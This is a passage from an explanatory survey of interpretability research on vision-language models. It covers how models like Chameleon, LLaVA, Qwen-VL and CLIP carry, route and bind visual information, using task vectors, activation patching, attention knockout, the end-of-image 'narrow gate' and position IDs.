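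Similarity doesn't show that the model uses the shared states, so they also tested whether changing those states changed its answers. They showed Chameleon an image with two colours and asked which colours it contained. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the hidden states at the positions of one colour with the output vector for a new colour word minus the output vector for the old one. A trial counted as a success only if the model named both the new colour and the colour they had left alone, which rules out a general push towards the new word. At the best layer, more than 80 percent of the 48 trials succeeded.

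The later layers of Chameleon can evidently use a word's vector at an image position, as the key–value argument predicts. But the researchers inserted the vector themselves and held it constant through all the remaining layers, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary image states are close enough to word vectors to have the same effect.

A second intervention comes closer to testing whether the model recalls a fact. SALMONN is a language model that also takes in sound. Wu and colleagues played it 1,000 animal sounds and asked whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the word vector for a different animal and subtracted the one for the real animal. As they increased the strength of this change, the answers shifted towards those that were correct for the inserted animal. The inserted word isn't the answer, so the model may have looked up a property of the new animal.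 But it may not have needed to, because the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "duck" could itself contain a component for "mammal".

Recalling a fact requires both a subject and a relation, and the relation seems to have a representation that works across modalities. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) gave VLMs five text examples of a task, such as "Greece" followed by "Athens". They recorded the hidden state at the token that separates the last question from its answer. This state is called a *task vector* because it summarises the task. They then gave the model an image without any instructions and copied the task vector into the same layer at the corresponding position.

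The six tasks were to name a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. The table gives average accuracy on image queries. Always repeating the most common answer from the examples would score 14 percent.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Task vector from the VLM | Task vector from its text-only base model |
|---|---|---|---|
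| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | 37% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | no base model |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 52% |

The last column is the most informative because Vicuna, the language model from which LLaVA was made, had never processed an image. A vector from Vicuna still made LLaVA name the capital of a country shown in a picture. Multimodal training apparently left the task's representation almost unchanged. For the same text examples, the two models' task vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs.

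In the first column, the prompt contained the same examples, but the models often just described the picture. Their activations must have contained something like the task vector, but they failed to apply it to an image until Luo and colleagues moved it to the right place. The evidence is weaker for subjects than for relations, because at the layer where task vectors from images and text shared clusters, the embeddings of the images and words themselves remained separate.

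*Circuit tracing* follows the subject through the network in more detail. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied it to Gemma-3-4B, the model from the portrait experiment. For each of its 34 MLP layers they trained a *transcoder*, a replacement that imitates the layer's output using a much larger set of features. Only 48 features can be active at once, so each one tends to stand for something recognisable. They then froze the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts at their values for a single prompt. With those fixed, the influence of feature s on a later feature t is

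A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the path from s to t. Adding up these influences gives a graph of how the answer came about.

For a photo of Mars, the graph runs from a general planet feature through more specific ones to a feature that represents both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. This joint feature contributes most to the output. The planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the photo contains neither.

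To test the graph, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and turned on features for Earth found with another photo. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. This shows that visual features lead to the word, but because both sets of features came from photos, it doesn't test whether the typed word "Mars" goes through the same joint feature. The study also covers only one model, and the researchers intervened on a copy of it in which transcoders had replaced the MLPs. They named and grouped the features by hand and judged the interventions qualitatively.

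Joint features appeared only from about layer 20. If the relevant facts are in early MLPs, the layers that use the name to look up a fact may already have run by the time the photo and the name lead to a common state. Other work has found largely separate circuits for the image and text versions of the same task, so the model may process the two inputs separately even if they lead to a shared state late in the network.

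These experiments all test whether a model can use what it learned from text when it is given images. There is also some evidence that what a model learns from images affects how it handles text. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the direction that separates a model's average text vector from its average image vector and removed it from the hidden states while the model answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy on a task about following movements described in words fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered accuracy on the movement task by only about 2 points.

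Chameleon thus processes text using something that its multimodal training introduced. The experiment doesn't test whether the model retrieves particular associations learned from pictures. In this model, the direction of the offset between image and text states also affects later computation, so not every key ignores it.

### When the match is missing

Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether a VLM can apply its language model's knowledge to images. Both used image encoders trained without text, and both deliberately left something out of the data used to train the model to connect images with words.

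In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected the image encoder DINOv2 to small Qwen3 language models. They trained only the projector between them, on questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" The training covered 1,216 specific categories, and in the strictest version it never paired an image with the name of any of the 53 broader categories, such as "animal" or "bird". The models still identified those broader categories in new images more often than chance. When the researchers replaced the language model's trained weights with random ones, performance dropped close to chance, so the link from koala to animal must have come from text.

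*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on concepts that had been removed from the paired images and text it was trained on. Its image encoder was a classifier that could recognise these concepts, such as pizzas and umbrellas, and its language model had learned the words for them. Shown pictures of these concepts, the model named the right one 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for a model trained on the full data. It described a pizza, for instance, as a large round pie with a crust.

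The two experiments differ mainly in which link was missing. In the taxonomy experiment, the projector had learned where to put images of koalas, and the language model could supply the rest from its stored knowledge of koalas. In the LLaVA experiment, the adapter had not been trained to turn images of a pizza into a state that matches the word "pizza", so the model couldn't use the knowledge attached to that state when given an image.

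The questions also differed in difficulty. "Is there an animal in this image?" supplies the word, so the model only has to judge whether it fits. Gideoni and colleagues, however, counted a concept as detected only if the model produced its name. A model that calls a pizza a pie might well have answered yes to "Is there a pizza in this image?", so part of the contrast between the two results could come from how the models were tested.

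A second experiment makes it less likely that the LLaVA model had forgotten the words during training. Gideoni and colleagues repeated the test with a frozen image classifier and a frozen GPT-2, training only the adapter between them, so GPT-2 could not forget any words. Detection of the missing concepts was even worse, at 1.2 percent, compared with 84 percent on the full data.

The taxonomy experiment also suggests what a projector learns. Xu and colleagues retrained the projector with the wrong images for each word. When they shuffled images within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins and "cardinal" with eagles, the models recognised birds about as well as before. When they shuffled images across categories, so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, the models did much worse on the broader categories. The language model's knowledge that crows are birds hadn't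 changed, so the model wasn't simply recognising a "crow" and applying a rule.

One explanation is that the projector learns a fairly smooth map that sends similar-looking images to nearby states. Birds look alike, so their images can all end up in a region that the language model associates with "bird". Kayaks and hummus don't look alike, and for them the projector may learn to get a "yes" to the question about crows without producing a state that otherwise resembles the word "crow". In a smaller test that fits this explanation, the researchers swapped whole categories, so that the names of birds all went with school supplies and vice versa. The average F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) on the broader categories was 51.5, compared with 57.5 without the swap, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Always giving the more common answer scored 34.7.

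The same explanation could account for why the LLaVA model called a pizza a pie. A smooth map would place an image of a pizza near similar-looking food in the adapter's training data, which is enough for the model to give a plausible description but not always the right name.

Gideoni and colleagues think, more generally, that much of the mismatch comes from the data, because images and captions contain different information, and that larger models won't remove it. They support this partly with a theorem about linear maps. Let vᵢ be the image vector for concept i and wᵢ its text vector. A linear map that takes every vᵢ to wᵢ exists if and only if Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0 whenever Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0. For example, if the image vectors satisfy "zebra = horse + stripes", the text vectors must too for such a map to exist.

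They then tested about 15,000 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK." Text models placed the right concept among the ten closest more than 75 percent of the time, while image models did so less than 45 percent of the time. So the two spaces have different structures, at least for these concepts, many of which are hard to photograph.

A useful map is still possible, because the theorem concerns exact relations and the analogies hold only roughly. If there are fewer concepts than dimensions, the image vectors may satisfy no exact relation, in which case a linear map can fit them all. The experiments with missing concepts are better evidence than the theorem of whether that map also works for concepts outside the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model did much better than the small one, so it is unclear how far scale would help.

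### CLIP encodes pairs that it doesn't match

In the LLaVA experiment, the adapter had never learned to connect certain images with words. A mismatch can also affect things that appear many times in a model's training data. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often gives the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" about the same score as the correct one. Researchers have described CLIP as a *bag-of-words* model because it seems to register the colours and shapes but not which colour belongs to which shape. This pairing is an in-context binding, held only in CLIP's vectors for that picture or caption.

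In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) checked whether the pairing is missing from those vectors or only from the comparison between them. They trained linear probes to predict the colour of a particular object, such as the cube in "blue cylinder and red cube". On CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the probes were right 96 percent of the time from the image vector and 100 percent from the text vector, compared with about 12 percent by chance. The test scenes used combinations of colour and object that weren't in the probes' training data.

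The result is more convincing for images than for text. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without connecting them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66 percent for images and 85 percent for text, so a high score alone doesn't prove that the vector contains the pairing. CLIP did clearly better on both, but text left less room for improvement.

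Koishigarina and colleagues found further evidence in a visual search task. They filled images with green spheres and red cubes, then added a single red sphere to half of them. Every image already contained red objects and spheres, so only the combination was new. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere with more than 80 percent accuracy among up to 35 objects, whereas matching the images to captions did no better than chance.

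If a linear probe can recover the pairing from each vector, a linear correction might be enough to make the two vectors comparable. The researchers kept both encoders frozen and replaced CLIP's usual score for an image vector f and a text vector g, the inner product f · g, with f · Ag, where A is a square matrix. They trained A to score correct captions above captions with the attributes swapped. The table compares the result with fine-tuning CLIP's own weights on similar examples. The first three rows use synthetic scenes with two objects, where guessing scores 50 percent, and the others use benchmarks with real photographs.

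| Test | CLIP | CLIP with matrix A | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% | 81% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr) | 60% | 84% | 91% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 48% | 81% | 86% |
| SugarCrepe, added details | 73% | 81% | 87% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced details | 80% | 82% | 85% |
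| SugarCrepe, swapped details | 62% | 74% | 75% |
| COCO, right caption ranked first | 30% | 41% | 41% |

The matrix removes nearly all of the failure on synthetic scenes. Because it can't add information to the text vectors, they must already have contained most of what the task required. Results on photographs are more mixed. The score on attributes, the test closest to the original problem, rises by only 6 points, though fine-tuning the whole model raises it by just 8. The matrix also makes CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

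Koishigarina and colleagues compared the directions that the image and text probes used to read the colours. On CLEVR, applying A raised the cosine similarity between these directions from 0.20 to 0.75. Both encoders had already represented which colour belonged to which object, but in different directions, so the inner product didn't capture the pairing. They suggest that CLIP's training never required the two directions to align. A batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in which object has which colour, so recognising the objects is usually enough to find the right caption.

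CLIP's encoders share no weights, so each represents the pair separately, yet a single matrix was enough to make them agree. So if a small correction closes a transfer gap in an adapter model, that does not by itself show that both routes lead to one stored entry and that the second route only needed better access to it.

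## How image information travels to the answer

CLIP only has to compare two finished vectors, but a VLM has to move information from the image to the position where it produces the answer. Suppose a photo shows a dog to the left of a cat, and the user asks "Where is the dog in relation to the cat?" The image tokens come first in the sequence, then the question tokens, then a last token, whose vector the model turns into the first word of the answer. Attention at each position can't draw on later ones, so information can pass from the image tokens to the question tokens but not back.

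That leaves two main ways for "left" to reach the last token. In the *direct pathway*, the last token gets visual information straight from the image tokens. In the *text-mediated pathway*, the question tokens take it up first, and the last token then gets it from them. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) defines the two pathways and tests which one VLMs normally use. Earlier studies, most of which measured or blocked attention, disagree about this.

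### From the image to the question

When the image enters the backbone, most of the information about an object is at the tokens that cover it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replaced some of LLaVA's 576 image tokens with an average image token and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. When they replaced the tokens covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 on average, LLaVA left out 72 percent of the objects it had mentioned in its descriptions and failed on 87 percent of questions such as "What is on the bed?" Replacing the few tokens with unusually long vectors, which some researchers had suggested summarise the whole image, affected at most about 5 percent of answers.

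In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) found the same concentration in LLaVA and the newer InternVL3.5. When they shuffled all the image tokens, LLaVA-7B named the objects in a photo slightly more often (62 percent, up from 58), but its score for locating them fell from 35 percent to 2. An object's tokens seem to carry its identity regardless of their order, but the model needs that order to locate the object.

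Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied the next step, from the image to the question. They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, on six kinds of questions that it could answer, and cut attention links in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Cutting the links from the question tokens to the image lowered the probability of the right answer at two depths. In layers 0 to 4 it fell by about 60 percent on average, mostly from cutting links to parts of the image that the question didn't mention. Around layer 10 it fell again, by about 21 percent for four of the six kinds of questions, mostly from cutting links to the objects in the question. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model first passes on a general impression of the image, then details of the relevant objects.

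In the middle layers, the information moves from the question to the last token. Cutting the last token's links to the question lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 30 percent, while cutting its links to the image had almost no effect. At about this depth, the logit lens shows the answer's probability at the last token rising from near zero to between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the kind of question. Later layers mainly capitalize the answer's first letter.

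Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, dispute the first of the two transfers. The attention weights at a position always add up to 1, so blocking attention to the image shifts that weight to other tokens. This can disrupt the model even if the image tokens had nothing useful to pass on. Models often put spare attention on tokens that contribute little content, called *attention sinks*, and Fan and colleagues suspected that image tokens act as attention sinks in the early layers.

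To test this, they took all the attention that the text gives to the image in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and moved it onto one randomly chosen image token. Accuracy on GQA, the dataset Zhang and colleagues also took their questions from, was 61.98 percent, compared with 61.95 normally and 57.41 with the image blocked outright. From layer 2 to layer 7, moving the attention onto the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start) instead lowered the average score on four benchmarks by only half a point.

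This is a better test of whether content moves than knockout is, because it keeps total attention on the image the same. It would also explain why the irrelevant parts of the image mattered most in the first transfer, since they make up most of the tokens and probably receive most of the attention. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, though. Zhang and colleagues measured probabilities rather than accuracy, and the early drop was smaller when they repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model.

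The studies do agree about the middle layers. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, blocking the image there lowered GQA accuracy from 62 to 52 percent, and moving the attention onto a single token lowered it to 49 percent. Only a few image tokens seem to matter at this stage. Masking the 10 percent that received the most attention in layers 9 to 15 lowered accuracy by 8 points, while masking the 10 percent that received the least had almost no effect. From layer 26 of 32 onward, the model could work without any image tokens.

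If so little information is exchanged in the early layers, the activations at the words "this building" in layers 1 to 4 of LLaVA-7B probably contain too little information from the photo to identify the Space Needle. This favours the more modest reading of the tracing result in those layers, that the copied activations only pointed the question back to the photo.

The layers involved also vary by model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads carry most of the information needed to name or locate an object. These heads are mainly in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL3.5.

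### Which pathway the model normally uses

Neo and colleagues also blocked attention, but found that the last token takes information about an object directly from its image tokens, in the middle to late layers. *What's in the Image?* (2024) reports evidence for the text-mediated pathway in image descriptions. When the generated tokens could not attend to the image, the descriptions still reached an F1 score of 0.4, using only the image information that the prompt's text tokens had absorbed. When the researchers instead blocked the prompt's text tokens from attending to the image, the descriptions failed completely, even though the generated tokens could still attend to the image.

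Knockout tests whether a model can manage without a link, which may differ from whether it normally uses it. Salazar and colleagues therefore relied mainly on activation patching. They paired images that have different answers to the same question, such as a photo with the dog on the left and its mirror image. They ran the model on both, then repeated the first run while copying in hidden states from the second, either at the image tokens, at the question tokens or at the last token. Their restoration score for a patch is

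R = (P_patched − P_first) / (P_second − P_first)

where each P is the probability of the second image's answer. A score of 1 means that the patch makes this answer as likely as it was in the second run, and 0 means that it has no effect. The wording is the same in both runs, so the question tokens can differ only in what they have taken up from the image.

Another version replaced the question tokens' states at every layer and left the image tokens unchanged. The two groups then carried conflicting information, and the answer showed which group the model followed. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on photos and on simple drawings of coloured shapes.

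| Task | Images | Answer follows the question tokens | Answer follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | Drawings | 0% | 100% |
| | Photos | 3% | 97% |
| Relating two objects | Drawings | 98% | 2% |
| | Photos | 91% | 9% |
| Locating one object | Drawings | 0% | 100% |
| | Photos | 90% | 10% |

Recognition uses the direct pathway. Patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer, so the object's identity stayed at the image tokens until it moved to the last token late in the network. Relations use the text-mediated pathway. Patching the image tokens changed the answer in the early layers, but not after the information had moved to the question tokens in the intermediate layers.

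Localisation switches pathways between photos and drawings. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because the model first has to find the object named in the question when a photo is busy, while each localisation drawing contains only one shape. This explanation is plausible for Qwen, but LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated pathway on the drawings as well, so the number of objects can't fully explain which pathway a model uses.

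The prompt can also change the pathway. When the prompt listed the possible answers ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), patching the question tokens began to change Qwen's answers on recognition. Perhaps the model uses the position of each option's word to compare that option with the image. Rewording the question without changing the task or the answer format had little effect.

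These results explain much of the earlier disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked the model to identify objects, the task for which Salazar and colleagues found the direct pathway. Zhang and colleagues asked about positions, relations and comparisons, and three of their six kinds of questions included the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?" Both the topics of these questions and the included answers make the model more likely to use the text-mediated pathway.

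The preferred pathways were the same in Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and in InternVL3.5-4B. But Salazar and colleagues tested only short answers on three tasks, and the result for recognition in photos comes from just 61 pairs. The relation task also requires the model to connect each noun to the right object in the photo. The next section examines this in-context binding.

### When the usual pathway is blocked

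The question tokens hold visual information even when the model doesn't normally use it. Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen an image of random noise and replaced the question tokens' states with those from a run on the real image. With answers restricted to the valid options, the model recognised the object in all of the drawings and 82 percent of the photos. In the earlier test, the same kind of patch had almost no effect on recognition because the image tokens carried a competing answer. With only noise in the image, the last token evidently used the visual information in the question tokens.

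Knockout experiments, which cut links between tokens, are consistent with this. Recognition normally uses the direct pathway from the image tokens to the last token, yet when the researchers cut those links at every layer, accuracy on photos rose by 1.4 points. Cutting the question tokens' links to the image lowered accuracy by 35 points on relations and 18 on localisation, but by less than 3 on recognition. From the knockouts alone, someone could have concluded that the direct pathway plays no part in any of these tasks.

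The evidence that the direct pathway can replace the text-mediated one is weaker. When Salazar and colleagues cut the last token's links to the question tokens, accuracy on relations in photos fell by only 1.5 points, which might mean that Qwen switched to the direct pathway. But they left the prompt's special tokens unblocked, such as the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and visual information could have reached the last token through those. The knockout of the direct pathway also left these tokens unblocked, although the noise experiment provides separate evidence that the question tokens are enough.

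The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are harder to reconcile. Patching suggested that it also uses the direct pathway for recognition, but when the researchers cut the question tokens' links to the image, its accuracy on drawn shapes fell from 100 to 24.5 percent, the same as with no image. Either the direct pathway doesn't work by itself in this model, or the knockout did more than remove information. Losing an attention sink could explain part of the drop, but Fan and colleagues measured a much smaller loss, about 7 points on average, when they blocked the image in the first layer.

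### The narrow gate

In some models, one special token carries most of the image information. Many VLMs mark the end of an image with an end-of-image token. Because it comes after all the image tokens, it can take in information from any of them and pass it to the text that follows. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) tested how much seven models depend on this token. They cut the text's links either to the end-of-image token or to all the image tokens before it. The table gives scores for answering questions (VQAv2) and for writing captions. A higher caption score means closer agreement with captions written by people.

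| Model | Questions: normal | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked | Captions: normal | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | – | 0.47 | 0.01 | – |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
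| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking the end-of-image token reduced performance more than blocking all the image tokens before it. Serra and colleagues call this token a *narrow gate*. Emu3 also relies on its end-of-image token, but less heavily. Blocking it halved the model's caption score, but blocking the image tokens hurt question answering more. In the other four models, the end-of-image token hardly mattered, and information reached the text from many image tokens.

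The scores of zero for LLaVA and Janus probably exaggerate how much those models rely on image tokens. A model that has lost the image should still guess some answers correctly, as Pixtral and VILA-U apparently did, so a score of zero suggests that the knockout also disrupted the model's general ability to answer.

Patching gives more direct evidence for the gate. Serra and colleagues showed the models photos of animals and replaced the state at the end-of-image token with the same token's state from a photo of another animal. At the best layers, the second animal became more probable than the first in about 90 percent of cases in Chameleon and 75 percent in Emu3. In LLaVA, the patch had no measurable effect.

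They also checked where the animal's identity was easiest to detect by counting how many of a state's 30 nearest neighbours came from photos of the same kind of animal. In Chameleon-7B, the image tokens gradually lost this information after layer 10, while the end-of-image token kept it. In LLaVA, the image tokens kept it throughout.

Chameleon and Emu3 differ from the other models in two ways. Their developers trained them from scratch on images and text, and both models turn an image into discrete tokens that describe local visual detail rather than meaning. Serra and colleagues list image generation as a third possible cause of the narrow gate. But Janus and VILA-U also generate images and have no narrow gate, so image generation alone is not enough to produce one. The comparison can't separate the other two possible causes, because Chameleon and Emu3 have both and the rest have neither.

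The architecture doesn't force a model to use the gate. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the end-of-image token from the text. Afterwards, the models did almost as well with the token blocked as with it available. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left them dependent on the token. These models therefore had to learn to use the image tokens instead, whereas Qwen could use its question tokens without further training.

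A VLM can have several routes for reading information from the image it is processing, so blocking one may not remove access to that information. But this all concerns activations, such as those that represent which side of the cat the dog is on. It doesn't show that the model can reach a fact in its weights by several routes, let alone that it has stored the fact twice. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if an MLP holds the link from the Space Needle to Seattle, that MLP runs at the image tokens, the question tokens and the last token. The direct and text-mediated pathways could both use this one entry, or only one might, if the building's vector matches the key at the image tokens but not at "this building".

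Zhang and colleagues repeated their knockouts on two sets of questions that require outside knowledge and saw the same stages. Those results show which positions the information passed through, but not which weights supplied the facts.

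## Associations made within a single prompt

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same list of features (red, blue, square, circle) as one with the colours swapped, so a model must track which colour goes with which shape to tell them apart. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. CLIP encodes these pairings but often fails to match them between image and text, whereas a VLM has to use them to answer questions.

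VLMs seem to represent a coloured shape by combining a code for its colour with a code for its shape, rather than by using a separate code for every combination. With separate codes, ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 codes instead of 20, and a combination that never occurred in training might have none. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced for pictures of single coloured shapes. Objects with the same colour or the same shape had moderately similar vectors. The similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from combined codes, and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. Combined codes can describe new combinations, but the model then needs some way to keep track of which colour goes with which shape.

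### Tags for linked items

Text-only models have the same problem with a prompt such as "The square is red and the circle is blue." *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that they solve it with *binding IDs*, vectors that work like tags. The model gives "square" and "red" one tag, and "circle" and "blue" another. To answer a question about the square, it retrieves the attribute with the same tag as the square.

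If the tags simply add to the rest of the state, the state z at an item is

z = f(item) + b(k)

where f(item) represents the item itself and b(k) is tag k. The tag is *content-independent*, meaning that b(1) is the same vector whether it marks a square or a city. This makes a testable prediction. Adding b(2) − b(1) to the state at "red", and subtracting it at "blue", should make the model answer that the square is blue, although the prompt still says red. Changing the tags does produce systematic errors of this kind. Moving the two attributes' activations to each other's places in the sequence, however, should leave the pairs intact, because each attribute takes its tag along.

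### Finding an object by its place

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for similar tags in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it several coloured shapes and an unfinished description, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". To complete it with "green triangle", the model has to work out which objects the description already covers, find the remaining one, and give its colour and shape without mixing in features of the others.

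The tags correspond to places in the picture, so they are called *position IDs*. A longer version of *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages, each with its own attention heads. The layer numbers are for Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers.

1. At the words "red square", heads in layers 12 to 16 match the description to the image tokens and retrieve that object's position ID.
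2. At the last token, heads in layers 18 and 19 use the IDs of the objects already described to select the ID of the missing one.
3. Also at the last token, heads in layers 20 to 27 use the selected ID to find the object's image tokens and retrieve its colour and shape.

The index therefore passes through the prompt tokens, while the features come directly from the image, so a single answer uses both visual pathways.

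Activation patching shows that the second stage selects a place rather than a colour. Suppose a picture has an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the prompt mentions the orange one, so the right answer is "purple". In a second picture, the triangles have swapped places, but the right answer is the same. If the selection heads carried the colour, copying their output from the second run into the first would change nothing. Instead, it moves the model's answer towards "orange", because the heads select the left, where the purple triangle is in the second picture and the orange one is in the first.

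In another experiment, Assouel and colleagues changed the tags at the image tokens themselves. They used pictures of four objects and prompts such as "In this image, the color of the square is". Attention finds relevant tokens by comparing a query with each token's *key*, a vector computed from its state. The researchers took the average difference D between the keys at two places, A and B, over many pictures with varying objects, and then edited the keys K in a new picture:

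K′(A) = K(A) + D

K′(B) = K(B) − D

This change gives the object at A the index for B, and the object at B the index for A. Making it from layer 21 onwards, where the feature-retrieval heads are, led the model to give the other object's colour in 93 to 99 percent of cases. The same change in earlier layers had much less effect. Since D is an average over many objects, it should contain little about any particular colour or shape, so the result is good evidence for a content-independent index.

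The 2026 version extends the tests to seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, changing the position ID at any of the three stages made every model switch animals more than 79 percent of the time. Assouel and colleagues tried a range of edit strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best results, so a typical edit may work less well than this figure suggests.

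They also inserted IDs measured in the description task into questions such as "what is the color of the object that is directly left of" another object. Accuracy rose in all five models that had room to improve. This suggests that both tasks use the same indices. It doesn't mean that the models became better at spatial reasoning, because the inserted ID already pointed to the right object.

In the Qwen models, a position ID mostly encodes where an object is relative to the others. The researchers kept one object in the centre of the picture and moved the other three around it, so that it became, for instance, the lower-right or upper-left member of the group. Its position ID changed with its place in the group. The tendency to encode relative position was weaker in the LLaVA models.

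### When objects share features

VLMs make more binding errors when the objects in a picture resemble one another. Assouel and colleagues compared three-by-three grids in which all nine objects had different colours and shapes with grids that showed the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. Position IDs were less distinct when objects shared colours and shapes, both at the words that described objects and at the last token.

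To test whether weak indices cause the errors, the researchers replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with an average state from pictures that had the same target position but few shared features. The table gives Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy in the 2025 version.

| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
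| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the loss. But it also gave the model the missing object's position, since the researchers chose the average by target position. The model still made about half of the additional errors with the right index, so these must have another cause, perhaps a failure to retrieve the features.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found one likely source of interference. When they asked a model to look for a target such as a green T among other letters, it attended mainly to letters that shared one feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts. People reduce this kind of confusion by looking at objects one at a time. The researchers trained VLMs to do something similar by writing the coordinates of each object before answering, and report that this eliminated the binding errors on their tasks. In Molmo-7B, which its developers had already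 trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. Swapping the attention patterns for two objects in layer 19 changed which coordinates the model wrote.

### Where the index comes from

Assouel and colleagues showed that VLMs use position IDs, but not which part of the model creates them. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested five models and concluded that most of the spatial information comes from the image encoder. The backbone can form its own indices at each object's tokens, but these are secondary and matter more when the encoder's information is degraded or missing.

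Linear probes on the image tokens identified almost perfectly whether an object was first, second or third in a row, before the backbone had processed anything. Probes trained only on object tokens also made consistent predictions for the background, dividing the picture into strips around each object's position. The objects in the synthetic pictures always occupied the same three places, so the probes may partly have detected location rather than order. Either way, the information extends well beyond the objects, which qualifies the conclusion of Assouel and colleagues that the IDs are stored locally in each object's image tokens. Their edits show that changing those tokens is enough to redirect the model, but other tokens may also hold useful information.

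Cui and colleagues then amplified the encoder's spatial signal across all image tokens in ordinary photographs. This corrected up to 55 percent of a model's wrong answers to spatial questions, so in many of those cases the information was present in the model but had too little effect on its answer.

Position IDs and binding IDs do the same job, but they must at least start out differently, because text never passes through the image encoder.

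### Telling the picture from the caption

A prompt can also contain two accounts that disagree. If a photo shows a dog on a beach and the caption describes a person riding a horse, the model has to bind each piece of content to its source before it can say what the photo showed. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, call this ability *source-modality monitoring*. They gave 11 VLMs mismatched photos and captions, and asked what was in either the image or the caption. Their measure is

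selectivity = (R − O) / (R + O)

where R is the number of answers that report the requested source and O the number that report the other one. A model that always uses the right source scores 1, and one that ignores the request scores about 0.

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were almost perfect, while many smaller models often gave the wrong source. Models that mark the start and end of an image with special tokens did better than those that don't, but they are also newer, so the markers may not be the only reason.

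The models can evidently also use arbitrary labels, whose meaning gives no clue to what they refer to. When the prompt called the photo "Dax" and the caption "Wug", and then asked about one of those names, Qwen and Gemma were again nearly perfect. InternVL3-14B did less well but was still far above chance.

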